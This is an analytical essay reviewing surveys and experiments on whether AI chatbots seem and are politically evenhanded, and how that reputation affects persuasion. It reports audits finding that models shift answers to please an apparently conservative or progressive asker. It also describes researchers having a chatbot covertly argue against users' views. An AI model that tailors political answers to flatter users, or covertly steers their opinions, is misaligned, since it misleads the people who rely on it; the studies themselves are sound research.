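
Interviews can show why people think AI assistants are neutral, but not how many people think so. *Action, Ease & Personalization* (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews conducted for the Center for News, Technology and Innovation in October 2025 with 53 people in India and the United States. All of them used chatbots at least weekly and followed current events. They generally viewed chatbots positively and the news media negatively. Many of the Indian interviewees regarded chatbots as neutral aggregators, with one calling them "nothing but a library", and several of the Americans called chatbots unbiased.

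Other interviewees worried about bias in chatbots, and the researchers describe the group as divided. They give no proportions because they chose interviewees for variety, not as a representative sample. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group that accuses AI products of left-wing bias, nevertheless took the interviews as a possible sign that AI users don't recognise slant.

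Some interviewees thought a chatbot could not be biased because it has no opinions. Others reasoned that an answer drawing on many outlets must balance out their slants. Only one person, an American, asked how much each source contributed, and wondered about an answer that was 70% Fox News. Most took links as a guarantee of accuracy and rarely opened them, and they judged an answer largely by the reputation of the outlets it cited. So part of the trust in chatbots comes from trust in news organisations, and an assistant that cites respectable outlets can look neutral whether or not it represents them fairly.

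Well over half of the interviewees recalled getting inaccurate information from a chatbot at least once, but none had stopped using chatbots because of it. They corrected the chatbot and carried on, though they were less forgiving of newspapers. Their responses suggest that ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong football schedule, may do little damage to trust in chatbots, but a hidden political instruction is a different kind of failure.

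### India, the United States and elsewhere

Interviewees in both countries complained that news outlets were politically slanted. The Americans wanted a chatbot to give them views from across the political spectrum in one place. The Indians were uniformly negative about television news, and many wanted to use a chatbot to avoid traditional news outlets altogether. Chatbots draw heavily on traditional outlets, so they are better placed to offer a range of views than to help people avoid those outlets.

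In the Digital News Report, 10% of respondents worldwide had used a chatbot for news in the past week, up from 7% a year earlier, but use varies widely by country. *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026), a Reuters Institute podcast in which one of the report's co-authors discusses the findings, gives figures of 14% for South Korea and 4% for the United Kingdom, the lowest anywhere, and describes the United States as stagnant. Countries where people trust chatbot news more also tend to use it more, and this correlation is much stronger than it is for social media. It again does not establish whether trust or use comes first.

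A third of the people who get news from chatbots have asked one to assess how reliable a news source is, which is much like asking it to referee. This ranks high among the uses in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is weak, and in Hungary and Romania, where few people trust the news. An assistant may only need a better reputation than the local press to serve as a referee in such places. But only a minority of people use chatbots for news, so a popular use among them can involve very few people.

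### Signs of a partisan divide

Surveys have found similar levels of trust in chatbots among Democrats and Republicans. Shin found that more than half of Democrats trusted political information from traditional media, compared with roughly a quarter of Republicans. About one in ten people in every group trusted chatbots. The Media Insight Project also found no significant difference between the parties in their confidence in chatbots. Only 9% of Republicans had a great deal of confidence in national news, close to the 5% of all respondents who had a great deal of confidence in chatbots.

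Equal trust from both parties is of little use if the level is low. Stray's rule for choosing between answers favours the one with the highest approval shared by both sides. Applied to sources, it would favour traditional media, at about 25% (the Republican figure), over chatbots, at about 10%. This comparison somewhat overstates shared trust in traditional media, because the category covers newspapers, television and radio of all political leanings, and a Republican and a Democrat who both say they trust it may be thinking of different outlets.

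Suspicion of bias differs more between the parties than trust does. In the 2024 poll by Rainie and Husser, 36% of Republicans thought AI answers were mostly biased against Republicans, compared with 15% of Democrats. Republicans were also somewhat more likely than Democrats to think the answers were biased against Democrats (23% to 14%), so part of the difference was a general wariness of AI. In the control group of DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, Republicans were again more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their own party. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Republicans also saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did when rating real AI answers for Westwood, Grimmer and Hall.

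Opinions of the companies have moved in the opposite direction. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of America's most visible companies, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). The partisan gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened. Gottfried and colleagues found that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, whereas two years earlier the parties had barely differed.

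Republicans think better of the companies than Democrats do but are more suspicious of the answers, which suggests that trust in an AI company and trust in its product are separate. Views of a company may still affect trust in its product over time. Democrats who come to see OpenAI as a Republican firm, for example, could start to look for political bias in ChatGPT. This need not happen to every company. Anthropic had a partisan gap of only 1 point and ranked 15th overall, compared with 68th for OpenAI, in a year when Anthropic quarrelled publicly with the Trump administration over military and surveillance uses of its models.

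### How large the reputation is, and who holds it

In the United States, between 11% and 17% of adults regard AI assistants as fair or trustworthy, depending on the question. Eleven percent considered them the fairest of four sources, and 12% trusted them for political information. In 2024, 12% said they were fair to Republicans and 17% said they were fair to Democrats. If the true figure is about one adult in eight, that is some 30 million people. Premise 1 is true if "many people" means tens of millions, but it doesn't describe the public as a whole, which rates assistants below the press.

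Trust is highest among young people and people who already use chatbots. Shin found that 17% of adults under 30 trusted chatbots' political information, compared with 6% of those aged 65 and over. In the poll by Caucus AI, 28% of all voters rated AI at least as accurate as the candidates, compared with 37% of voters of colour and nearly half of Black voters. Voters undecided about the congressional elections, whom campaigns most want to reach, were less likely to expect to use a chatbot to learn about candidates (9%) than Democratic voters (15%) or Republican voters (17%).

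When Rainie and Husser asked Americans directly about fairness, more than six in ten were unsure. Nobody seems to have asked a national sample the same question since. Many of those who were unsure will have formed an impression by now, perhaps from a chatbot's own answers or from politicians who call it biased.

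## Whether assistants are as evenhanded as people suppose

People who think AI assistants are fair may be wrong. If they are, a scandal that lowers their trust corrects a mistake, and nobody loses anything worth protecting. Researchers have measured the slant of assistants' answers in several ways, and their results don't all agree. Most American tests find that assistants lean left, but how far depends heavily on the product, the question and who seems to be asking.

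### Three ways to measure slant

A common way to test an assistant for political bias is to give it a political quiz written for people. Brookings did this with seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed much as Washington's politics shifted. Quizzes are easy to run and repeat, but people rarely ask an assistant to fill one in, and a forced choice between agreeing and disagreeing rules out the reply an evenhanded assistant would give. The wording can also skew the score. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) found that agreement counts as right-wing for 36 of the 62 statements in the popular Political Compass Test and as left-wing for only 20, so a model that tended to agree whatever the statement said would score as right-wing.

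Another method is to show people answers without naming the model and ask whether they see a slant. These blind ratings use ordinary questions and free-form answers, and they measure something close to reputation. But raters can't notice when an answer leaves out an argument they have never heard, and they may mistake an unwelcome fact for slant.

Researchers can also compare a model's texts with the positions that parties have declared. This method doesn't rely on anyone's impressions, but a model can be close to a party without favouring it. Suppose a model is neutral on every issue, scoring 0 on a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for). A party with strong views is 2 points away on most issues, and a party with mild views is 1 point away, so the neutral model is closer to the mild party.

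### What American raters saw

In 2025, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models from eight companies and had 10,007 Americans compare the answers in pairs, which produced 180,126 ratings. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. Raters saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which they rated closest to neutral.

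The most persuasive finding is that Democrats also saw a left-wing slant. If raters had simply called every disagreement bias, Democrats would have found the same answers balanced or right-wing. Raters are also unlikely to have mistaken facts for slant, because the topics were mostly conflicts of values, such as the death penalty. But the researchers deliberately chose contentious topics, so their results are weak evidence of how often a typical user gets a slanted answer.

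When the researchers instructed the models to take a neutral stance, raters saw less slant, judged the answers better and trusted them more. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models. So any deployer can remove some of the slant with an instruction. But the neutral answers also contained more words like "balance" and "complex", and ratings alone can't show whether people were responding to fairer coverage or to a more careful tone. The coverage was fair in at least one case, a Google model's answer on the death penalty that gave strong arguments from both sides.

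### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026 the Washington Post put the same researchers' questions to six newer models. A reporter read each answer and marked whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek's V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 7% and presented both sides in the other 93%. Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab advertises as conservative, gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers.

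The Post asked about 30 questions, so the three-point gap between Claude and Grok amounts to a single answer. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is far too big to dismiss that way, but the Post measured it in a setup that no member of the public uses. It limited answers to 30 words and reached the models through programming interfaces, with its own system prompt. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context, while OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. The word limit can't fully explain those answers, because Gemini fitted both sides into 30 words.

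The scoring also has a weakness, because it rewards a model for finding two sides to everything. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour when asked whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. The Decoder objects that the right-leaning position on some topics conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights, so a one-sided answer isn't necessarily biased. That may excuse a few answers, but GPT-5.5 also endorsed abolishing the electoral college and adopting single-payer health care, and no scientific consensus settles either question.

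A measurement of an assistant's political lean may be out of date within a year. In 2025, raters found DeepSeek's models indistinguishable from neutral on average and xAI's Grok models among the most left-leaning. A year later, another test found DeepSeek's models the second most one-sided, after OpenAI's, and Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model. The two tests differ, so some of this change may not be real. Google's models came closest to neutral in both.

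### Six models and eight Swedish parties

Researchers in Sweden got a milder result in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026). Before the September 2026 election, they combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech or a letter to the editor. They asked six models to write each text without specifying a side, then in favour of the proposal, and then against it, which produced 148,302 texts. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the texts on a five-step scale from purely for the proposal to purely against it.

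The Social Democrats, the largest party, were closest to all six models, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) quotes Bruinsma as saying that the models often end up towards the middle of Swedish politics. Grok differed from the other five models on migration, crime and gender. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, it scored +1.2, while the others averaged about zero.

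These scores are limited evidence of the models' politics. The five other models averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender, but also +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, a proposal that leans the other way politically. Their texts apparently tended to favour whatever proposal the prompt contained, which makes their distance from each party harder to measure and could hide a real lean. The researchers had also not finished checking the automatic sorting against human coders.

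The texts for which the researchers specified a side are better evidence of evenhandedness. The models complied with 83% to 93% of requests for a text in favour of a proposal and 97% to 99% of requests for one against it. An assistant that helps both sides make their case meets one part of the definition of evenhandedness, even if its answers lean to one side when the user doesn't specify one.

In a similar test with American issues, all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that political context explains the difference, because Sweden is generally further to the left than the United States. If they are right, the same answers could be centrist by Swedish standards and left-wing by American ones.

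### Answers that depend on who is asking

An audit that asks a model each question in only one wording assumes that the model has a fixed position. Törnberg and Schimmel tested this assumption in April 2026 on six models from five developers. They took 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ widely and varied only a short opening in which the asker stated a political identity. For the 30 most divisive questions, they also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear.

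| What the asker says | Questions on which the model answers more like Democrats | How often the model names the Democratic answer as the one the asker wants |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% | 75% |
| "As a progressive Democrat" | 85–93% | 87% |
| "As a conservative Republican" | 14–43% | 19% |

The models changed their answers a lot for a Republican asker and only a little for a Democratic one. When asked to describe the person behind an unlabelled question, they nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that audits partly measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear. A score from a single prompt therefore combines the model's initial lean, its adjustment to the presumed asker, and any slant in the questions.

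The models may have taken "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer as a conservative Republican would. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the models with the strongest left lean moved furthest to the right, which they think compliance alone would not produce. But compliance could produce this pattern if every model ended up at roughly the same conservative answer, because those that started furthest left would have the furthest to move.

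The starting lean also remains when the user shows no political affiliation. When the opening described a student, a retiree or an ordinary American, the answers moved less than a tenth as far as they did for the Republican. A single-prompt audit may therefore be fairly accurate about the answers a stranger with no visible politics gets, but inaccurate for a declared conservative.

Few people state their party before asking a question, but an assistant with memory may pick it up from earlier conversations. CITP audited 160 ChatGPT users in five states in the last days before the 2026 midterms. With memory on, answers moved only slightly toward the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The slant came from what the answers emphasised, while their sources and tone hardly differed. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only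 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. This finding may not extend to every product or question, since McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that chatbots do recommend candidates.

The Princeton results are preliminary, but they are the better guide to what people read because they come from real accounts and full answers. They also suggest that slant could build trust, since readers are likely to see an answer that tilts slightly toward their own side as fair. Cen, a researcher on an MIT study of election answers, told Fortune (2025) that it could be better for a model to start with a fairly generic political answer and let the conversation shape the rest.

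### How developers grade themselves

OpenAI's test for political bias, published in October 2025, uses about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic comes in five versions, ranging from angry liberal to angry conservative. A version of GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without a valid reason. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias.

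That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. That is still far below the 80% that the Post found for GPT-5.5, a later model. An answer that gives only the case for abolishing the electoral college would be selective coverage by OpenAI's own criteria, so the dispute isn't only over definitions. Different prompts and settings probably explain much of the gap, but nobody outside OpenAI can check how much without access to ordinary conversations.

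OpenAI found that angry liberal questions pulled its models away from objectivity more than angry conservative ones did. This seems to contradict Törnberg and Schimmel, but both could be right if a model starts left of centre. A conservative user then shifts it more, but across the middle, so a liberal user who pushes it further left may leave it further from neutral.

Anthropic puts more weight on equal treatment. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5 covered evenhandedness, the ability to offer opposing perspectives, and refusals. Anthropic tests election integrity separately from political evenhandedness.

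Hall, one of the three researchers behind the 2025 ratings, calls these efforts serious but objects that both companies use their own models as judges. A model may not detect a slant it shares, and his team found that AI grades often diverge from what Americans perceive. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) suggests how large the error could be. Three AI judges rated a deliberately balanced answer on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left) and gave it +15.5 on average. The same judges scored a role-play test in which seven of eight models averaged between +25 and +39. If a balanced answer really scores +15.5, those models lean left by only about half as much as their scores suggest, and a developer that trained its model until such judges scored it at zero would make it lean right.

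The same error matters less in the Princeton audit, which also used AI judges. The audit compares answers to the same question with memory on and off, so a constant bias in the judges cancels out.

### Whether neutrality is possible at all

Fisher and colleagues object that complete political neutrality is impossible, and the shifting zero point strengthens their objection. Someone has to decide where the middle is, and it differs between American and Swedish politics. Ceren Budak, a professor at the University of Michigan, told Schaul that the data behind AI models tends to reflect the values of rich, Western, educated people. If she is right, two parties could both find an assistant fair because its answers reflect an assumption that neither party questions.

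The usual reply is that neutrality can be approximated, and the measurements support this. A model that gives one side's case in 7% of its answers is closer to the centre than one that does so in 80%, even if nobody knows exactly where the centre is. Equal treatment can be tested without locating a centre, by asking a model for the best case on each side and comparing the two. And if one instruction makes both parties' supporters see less slant, a developer that leaves the slant in place can't justify it by saying neutrality is impossible.

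A developer that only approximates neutrality must still decide which questions are open, such as whether to present two sides on conquest for resources. Hall advises companies to consider which values they regard as non-negotiable. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed instead making the default as neutral as possible and letting users personalise the rest. That would satisfy many individuals, but two people in an argument could no longer use the assistant as a referee, because each would have a different version.

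### Whether less trust would be healthier

Some researchers would welcome a fall in trust. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), about a Danish test of several leading chatbots, advises against using them for political guidance, and the researchers urge people to treat them critically and cautiously. Factual errors are a reason for caution, as well as slant. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and that nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Anyone who relies on such answers without checking them trusts them too much, even if the answers are fair.

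Trust in an assistant is warranted when the assistant behaves as the user expects on the kind of question they ask. So the same user can trust an assistant too much on some questions and too little on others. Someone who asks for the best arguments on each side of a wealth tax will probably get a decent version of both. But a user who asks whether to have a wealth tax, and treats the reply as a neutral judge's verdict, is trusting several leading models more than the evidence supports.

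A fall in trust is good only if the assistants that lose it are slanted. Suppose 100 people rely on a slanted assistant and another 100 on a fair one, and a scandal about the slanted one drives away half of each group. Fifty people have stopped relying on a slanted assistant, but another fifty have given up a fair one for no good reason. Advice to distrust all chatbots equally has the same defect. Information about particular products is more useful, though it goes out of date with every new model.

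The advice also matters less for the general public, because only about one American in eight trusts assistants on politics. Habitual users are the most at risk of trusting them too much.

### How users miss a slant that raters see

Some of those habitual users call chatbots unbiased, while thousands of raters saw a slant. The raters read answers on 30 topics that researchers had picked because Americans argue about them. Most users' questions are about something else, so a person can use an assistant every day for a year without seeing an answer about the death penalty.

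Raters also had two answers to compare, while a user normally sees one. Selective emphasis is hard to spot in a single answer. A reply that argues against the death penalty on grounds of fairness can seem complete until the reader sees another that mentions deterrence and victims' families. An assistant's memory of the user may make this harder, since it tilts the emphasis toward views the user already holds.

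Many users never judge a chatbot's political answers. Some told interviewers that a chatbot has no opinions, or that drawing on many outlets cancels out their slants, but they based this on how they thought the technology worked. A fair-minded person could hold such a belief for years without testing it. Researchers could show these users political answers from their own accounts beside answers from rival chatbots, with the chatbots' names removed, to find out whether they would notice a slant.

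## How perceived neutrality affects what people believe

Someone who thinks a chatbot has no opinions may accept a claim from it that they would dismiss from a politician. Premise 2, that a reputation for evenhandedness makes assistants more useful and more persuasive, depends on this. Psychologists have studied the effect of a speaker's reputation since the 1940s, and researchers have recently run similar experiments with AI. The results support only part of the premise. People resist a source they suspect of bias, and an assistant loses influence when someone accuses it of bias. But telling people that a message comes from AI often makes it no more convincing, and sometimes less.

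### Why a speaker's stake matters

Source credibility is the degree to which an audience believes that a speaker knows the truth (expertise) and is willing to tell it (trustworthiness). A car dealer may know more about a used car than anyone else, but buyers discount the dealer's praise because they would hear it even if the car were a wreck. They learn more when a mechanic with nothing to sell praises the car.

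Suppose a voter thinks a claim about a tax plan is as likely to be true as false. An impartial analyst would make the claim with a probability of 80% if it were true and 20% if it were false, so a voter who hears it from the analyst should become 80% sure of it. A spokesman for a party that the claim helps would make it with a probability of 95% if it were true and 80% if it were false, so hearing it from the spokesman should leave the voter only 54% sure. But if the party can make the claim through an assistant that the voter believes is impartial, the voter will be 80% sure. This calculation applies only to claims made without evidence. A speaker who offers evidence that the voter can check depends much less on reputation.

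Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students identical articles under different names. One article, on whether anyone could yet build a nuclear submarine, carried the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in some booklets and the Soviet newspaper Pravda in others. Across four topics, opinions moved toward the article's position in a net 23.0% of cases under a trusted name and 6.6% under a distrusted one. The students scored about the same on a factual quiz in both cases, so they had learned as much from the sources they distrusted but were less willing to believe them.

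The name on an article also affected how fair it seemed. Among students who already agreed with an article, 78% called its presentation fair when it carried a trusted name and 61% when it carried a distrusted one. A reputation for fairness may partly sustain itself, because it makes the same text look fairer. This could be another reason habitual users miss a slant that raters see in unlabelled answers.

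Four weeks later, the advantage of the trusted sources had disappeared. Agreement with them had fallen and agreement with the distrusted sources had risen, leaving net changes since before the reading of about 12% for trusted sources and 14% for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss thought that the students still remembered much of the content but no longer connected it with its source, so they stopped discounting what they had read from Pravda. Psychologists call the delayed rise a "sleeper effect". For many years, the follow-up studies that reported a sleeper effect relied mostly on the decline for trusted sources, and the rise for distrusted ones was not statistically significant by itself. The fading would matter little to a campaign group that borrowed an assistant's reputation in the last week before an election, because people would vote before the advantage wore off.

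The experiment had no neutral baseline, so it can't show whether the trusted names made the claims more persuasive or the distrusted names made them less so. Hovland and Weiss leaned towards the second explanation. If they were right, a reputation for neutrality mainly protects an assistant from the skepticism that people apply to partisans. A campaign group would still gain a lot from having such an assistant repeat its claims, because people would be skeptical of anything the group published under its own name.

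### The machine heuristic

People often judge a source by a mental shortcut, or heuristic, instead of examining its claims. Sundar and Kim call it the "machine heuristic" when people credit a computer's output with the qualities they associate with machines. People using this heuristic assume that a machine follows rules and has no feelings or interests, so they conclude that its answer must be impartial. The interviewees who said that a chatbot can't be biased because it has no opinions were reasoning this way. The shortcut works well enough for a pocket calculator, but it fails when a campaign group has written a chatbot's system prompt, because the chatbot may follow its rules perfectly while the rules themselves are partisan.

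Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes four experiments in which Zakary Tormala and Louise Lu found signs of the heuristic. Participants read a message that argued against their position on a policy issue. The text was the same, but some believed that AI had generated it and others that people had written it. Those who believed it came from AI were more open to the argument, more willing to share it and look for more information, and less hostile to the other side. They thought that AI did not intend to persuade them, was not inherently biased, and had access to a great deal of information. The first two beliefs concern trustworthiness, and the third concerns expertise.

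In an experiment described in the University of Florida's *Don't Believe Everything You Read Online*, Won-Ki Moon and Lee Ann Kahlor showed participants a false Twitter post attacking an American political party over climate change, nuclear energy or COVID-19, then a correction that cited either human scientists or AI. People usually rate a correction by whether it helps their party, but participants did this less when the correction cited AI. They also lost some trust in false stories that favoured their own party after the AI correction. This is close to how both sides need to treat a referee, but the experiment measured how credible people found the posts and corrections, not what they went on to believe about the issues.

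### When the AI label changes nothing, or hurts

The most direct test of whether an AI label changes how persuasive a message is found no significant effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but some participants were told the author was an "expert AI model", some were told it was a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. With the AI label, it rose 0.11 points more than with no label and 1.04 points less than with the human expert label, and neither difference was statistically significant. Given the margin of error, the AI label could have added at most about 2 points to the effect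 of an unlabelled message.

Goel (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, reports a similar result for conversations. All participants talked to ChatGPT about a false or unsupported belief they held, but some thought they were talking to a human expert, some to ChatGPT and some to a layperson. The conversations reduced confidence in the beliefs, and 29% of participants switched to a more accurate one. Believing the speaker was a human expert increased the change, while believing it was ChatGPT did not.

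Other experiments found that an AI label makes text seem less persuasive or credible. In *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*, Teigen, Madsen and colleagues (2024) asked 199 people in Britain how likely a fictional character would be to act on an argument. For political arguments, the average answer on a 100-point scale was 73 when a political analyst had supposedly written the text, 66 for an average citizen, 62 for an AI trained on political data and 55 for an ordinary AI. The gaps between the citizen and the two AIs could be due to chance. Participants were also guessing someone else's reaction, and people may overestimate how much others distrust machines. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Morosoli, van der Goot and colleagues (2025) found that 207 participants considered news items less credible with an AI label than with a journalist's, whether or not the items were about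 politics.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that after an online debate, people who believed their opponent was an AI had moved closer to the opponent's view than people who believed it was human. But this is a correlation, and some of them may have decided their opponent was an AI because it had argued so well.

| Experiment | AI compared with | What the researchers measured | Result for AI |
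|---|---|---|---|
| Tormala and Lu | People | Openness to an opposing argument | Better |
| Moon and Kahlor | Human scientists | Partisan bias in ratings of a fact-check | Better |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Policy expert, or no label | Change in support for a policy | No clear difference |
| Goel | Human expert, layperson | Change in confidence in a false belief | No gain from the AI label |
| Teigen and colleagues | Experts, average citizen | Expected effect on a fictional person | Worse, most clearly against experts |
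| Morosoli and colleagues | Journalist | Credibility of a news item | Worse |

### What may reconcile the results

Part of the explanation may be that an AI label makes a source seem less biased but also less able to understand the subject. Morosoli and colleagues cite a study by Hong and others in which Americans thought AI journalists less biased than human ones on politically sensitive topics, but still found the humans more credible. Whether the label helps then depends on what people think of the alternative. A policy expert knows the subject and, on a question like paying student athletes, arouses little suspicion, so an AI has no advantage. People are much more suspicious of a human opponent in a political argument, so an AI's apparent lack of motive helps there. Moon and Kahlor did compare AI with scientists, but on climate change and COVID-19, where many partisans suspect scientists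 of taking sides.

The topics fit this explanation too. Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which Americans were not polarised, to leave room for persuasion, so there was little distrust for an AI label to reduce. Goel's experiment fits less well, because it covered beliefs as divisive as whether there was fraud in the 2020 election, and the ChatGPT label still didn't help.

The experiments also measured different things. Being open to an argument is a step short of believing it, and both experiments that measured a change in people's own views found no benefit from the label. The messages in those two experiments contained a lot of evidence, which may persuade readers regardless of who supplies it. The same Stanford article describes three surveys by Robb Willer's team in which readers did not know who had written a message. AI-written messages persuaded them about as well as human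 ones, and readers attributed this to logic and clearly presented facts. In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, an experiment with 3,231 people in Britain and the United States, evidence and a respectful tone made people more open to other views. Whether the argument came from a supporter of their own party or the opposing one had no significant effect.

Reputation probably matters more when there is less evidence. A voter who asks an assistant which of two candidates is more honest and gets a one-line verdict has little to judge it by except the source. None of these experiments tested such verdicts. The AI-label experiments also did not compare a supposedly neutral assistant with one that carried a party's name, which is the comparison most needed for premise 2.

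### What an accusation of bias costs

DiGiuseppe and Robison came closer to that comparison by telling people that an ordinary assistant was biased against them. They did this in the experiment in which they also asked 2,144 Americans which way ChatGPT leaned. Each participant held at least one belief that academic economists generally reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Participants discussed it with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to persuade them of the economists' view without making anything up.

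Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. One group saw a blank screen. A second read an even-handed caution that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts. A third read a "light" warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. The fourth read a "heavy" version, which added details about the politics of OpenAI's Sam Altman and a photograph of him with a leader of that party. Republicans read that Altman had compared Donald Trump to Hitler, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. The researchers used only true information about Altman and genuine photographs.

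| What participants saw first | Average change in the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) | Loss of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Blank screen | −1.20 | – |
| Even-handed caution | about −1.17 | 2% (not significant) |
| Light partisan warning | −0.93 | 23% |
| Heavy partisan warning | −0.86 | 28% |

Over 1,000 conversations, the blank-screen group's average would add up to 1,200 points of correction and the heavy-warning group's to 860. The 340-point difference equals what 283 conversations without a warning would achieve. Some people reversed their view completely, meaning they stopped agreeing with the mistaken belief at all or sided with the economists. Among those who had held the belief strongly, 34.4% reversed their view in the blank-screen group and 22.1% in the heavy-warning group, a difference of 123 reversals per 1,000 conversations. That figure doesn't apply to people who held the belief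 only moderately.

People who had just read a short warning that ChatGPT favoured their opponents, and had seen its maker beside one of them, changed their views 28% less than people who had seen a blank screen. So most of the persuasion seems to have come from ChatGPT's arguments, and a smaller part from its reputation. But the difference between complete trust and complete distrust could be larger than 28%, because some people in the blank-screen group already suspected a bias, and some who read the warning may not have believed it.

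The accusation alone caused the loss, since the model and its instructions were the same for everyone. Nobody had caught ChatGPT misleading anyone. DiGiuseppe and Robison told Republicans that it leaned left and Democrats that it leaned right, and the effect on persuasion didn't differ significantly between the two groups. A large company with a long public record has usually done something each side can hold against it, so a politician who wants voters to ignore an assistant can easily damage its reputation, depleting public trust even when nobody has misused it.

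The transcripts suggest that the warning worked by leading people to treat ChatGPT as an opponent. Those who had read the heavy version wrote more and argued back more, and showed little sign of dismissing the model's points. DiGiuseppe and Robison connect this to motivated reasoning, in which people look for interpretations that suit their side.

The accusation also made the assistant less useful, which is the other half of premise 2. After the heavy warning, people were less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again (d = −0.20, where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations) and less supportive of politicians who use it to research policy (d = −0.24). General trust in chatbots to provide reliable information fell by less (d = −0.10). If trust follows a bell curve, that would put the average person who read the warning at about the 46th percentile of those who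 did not. This drop is small, but it came from one screen of text, and politicians can repeat an accusation for years.

### Suspicion of motives and suspicion of mistakes

The even-handed caution had no effect, but a different general warning did reduce persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans, who talked to a model instructed to change their minds on a political question. Some first read that language models can have motives beyond providing accurate information, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. Across the two experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48%. In one experiment, also telling some participants which side the AI would argue made no significant further difference.

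The most likely explanation is that the warnings raised different suspicions. The warning that failed described bias as a flaw designers were trying to fix and advised people to treat AI as a helpful tool. The warning that worked said the chatbot might be trying to manipulate them. Psychologists have long found that people resist more once they recognise that someone is trying to persuade them. The two experiments also used different topics and models, so the wording may not explain the whole difference in results. But the pattern fits the interviews in which habitual users shrugged off a chatbot's mistakes.

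The warning did not significantly lower trust in generative AI in general. People can apparently be wary in one conversation without thinking much worse of the technology. The warning may have made them resist good arguments as well as bad ones, a question Orchinik and Rand leave for future research.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

All of these experiments paid people to read a message or have a conversation about a chosen topic, which rarely happens in ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and gave 3,160 registered voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used an unmodified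 chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw the subject mentioned, and those who did usually saw only a few sentences about it.

The results of the open conversation fit poorly with premise 2. Participants rated it 1.28 standard deviations more biased than a chat about an unrelated subject, a very large difference, yet it changed their minds about ten times as much as the covert version did. A long and detailed argument evidently persuades many people who can see that it is one-sided. Trust may have made the covert version slightly more persuasive. It moved people who had trusted the chatbot beforehand by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021, but this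 difference could easily be due to chance.

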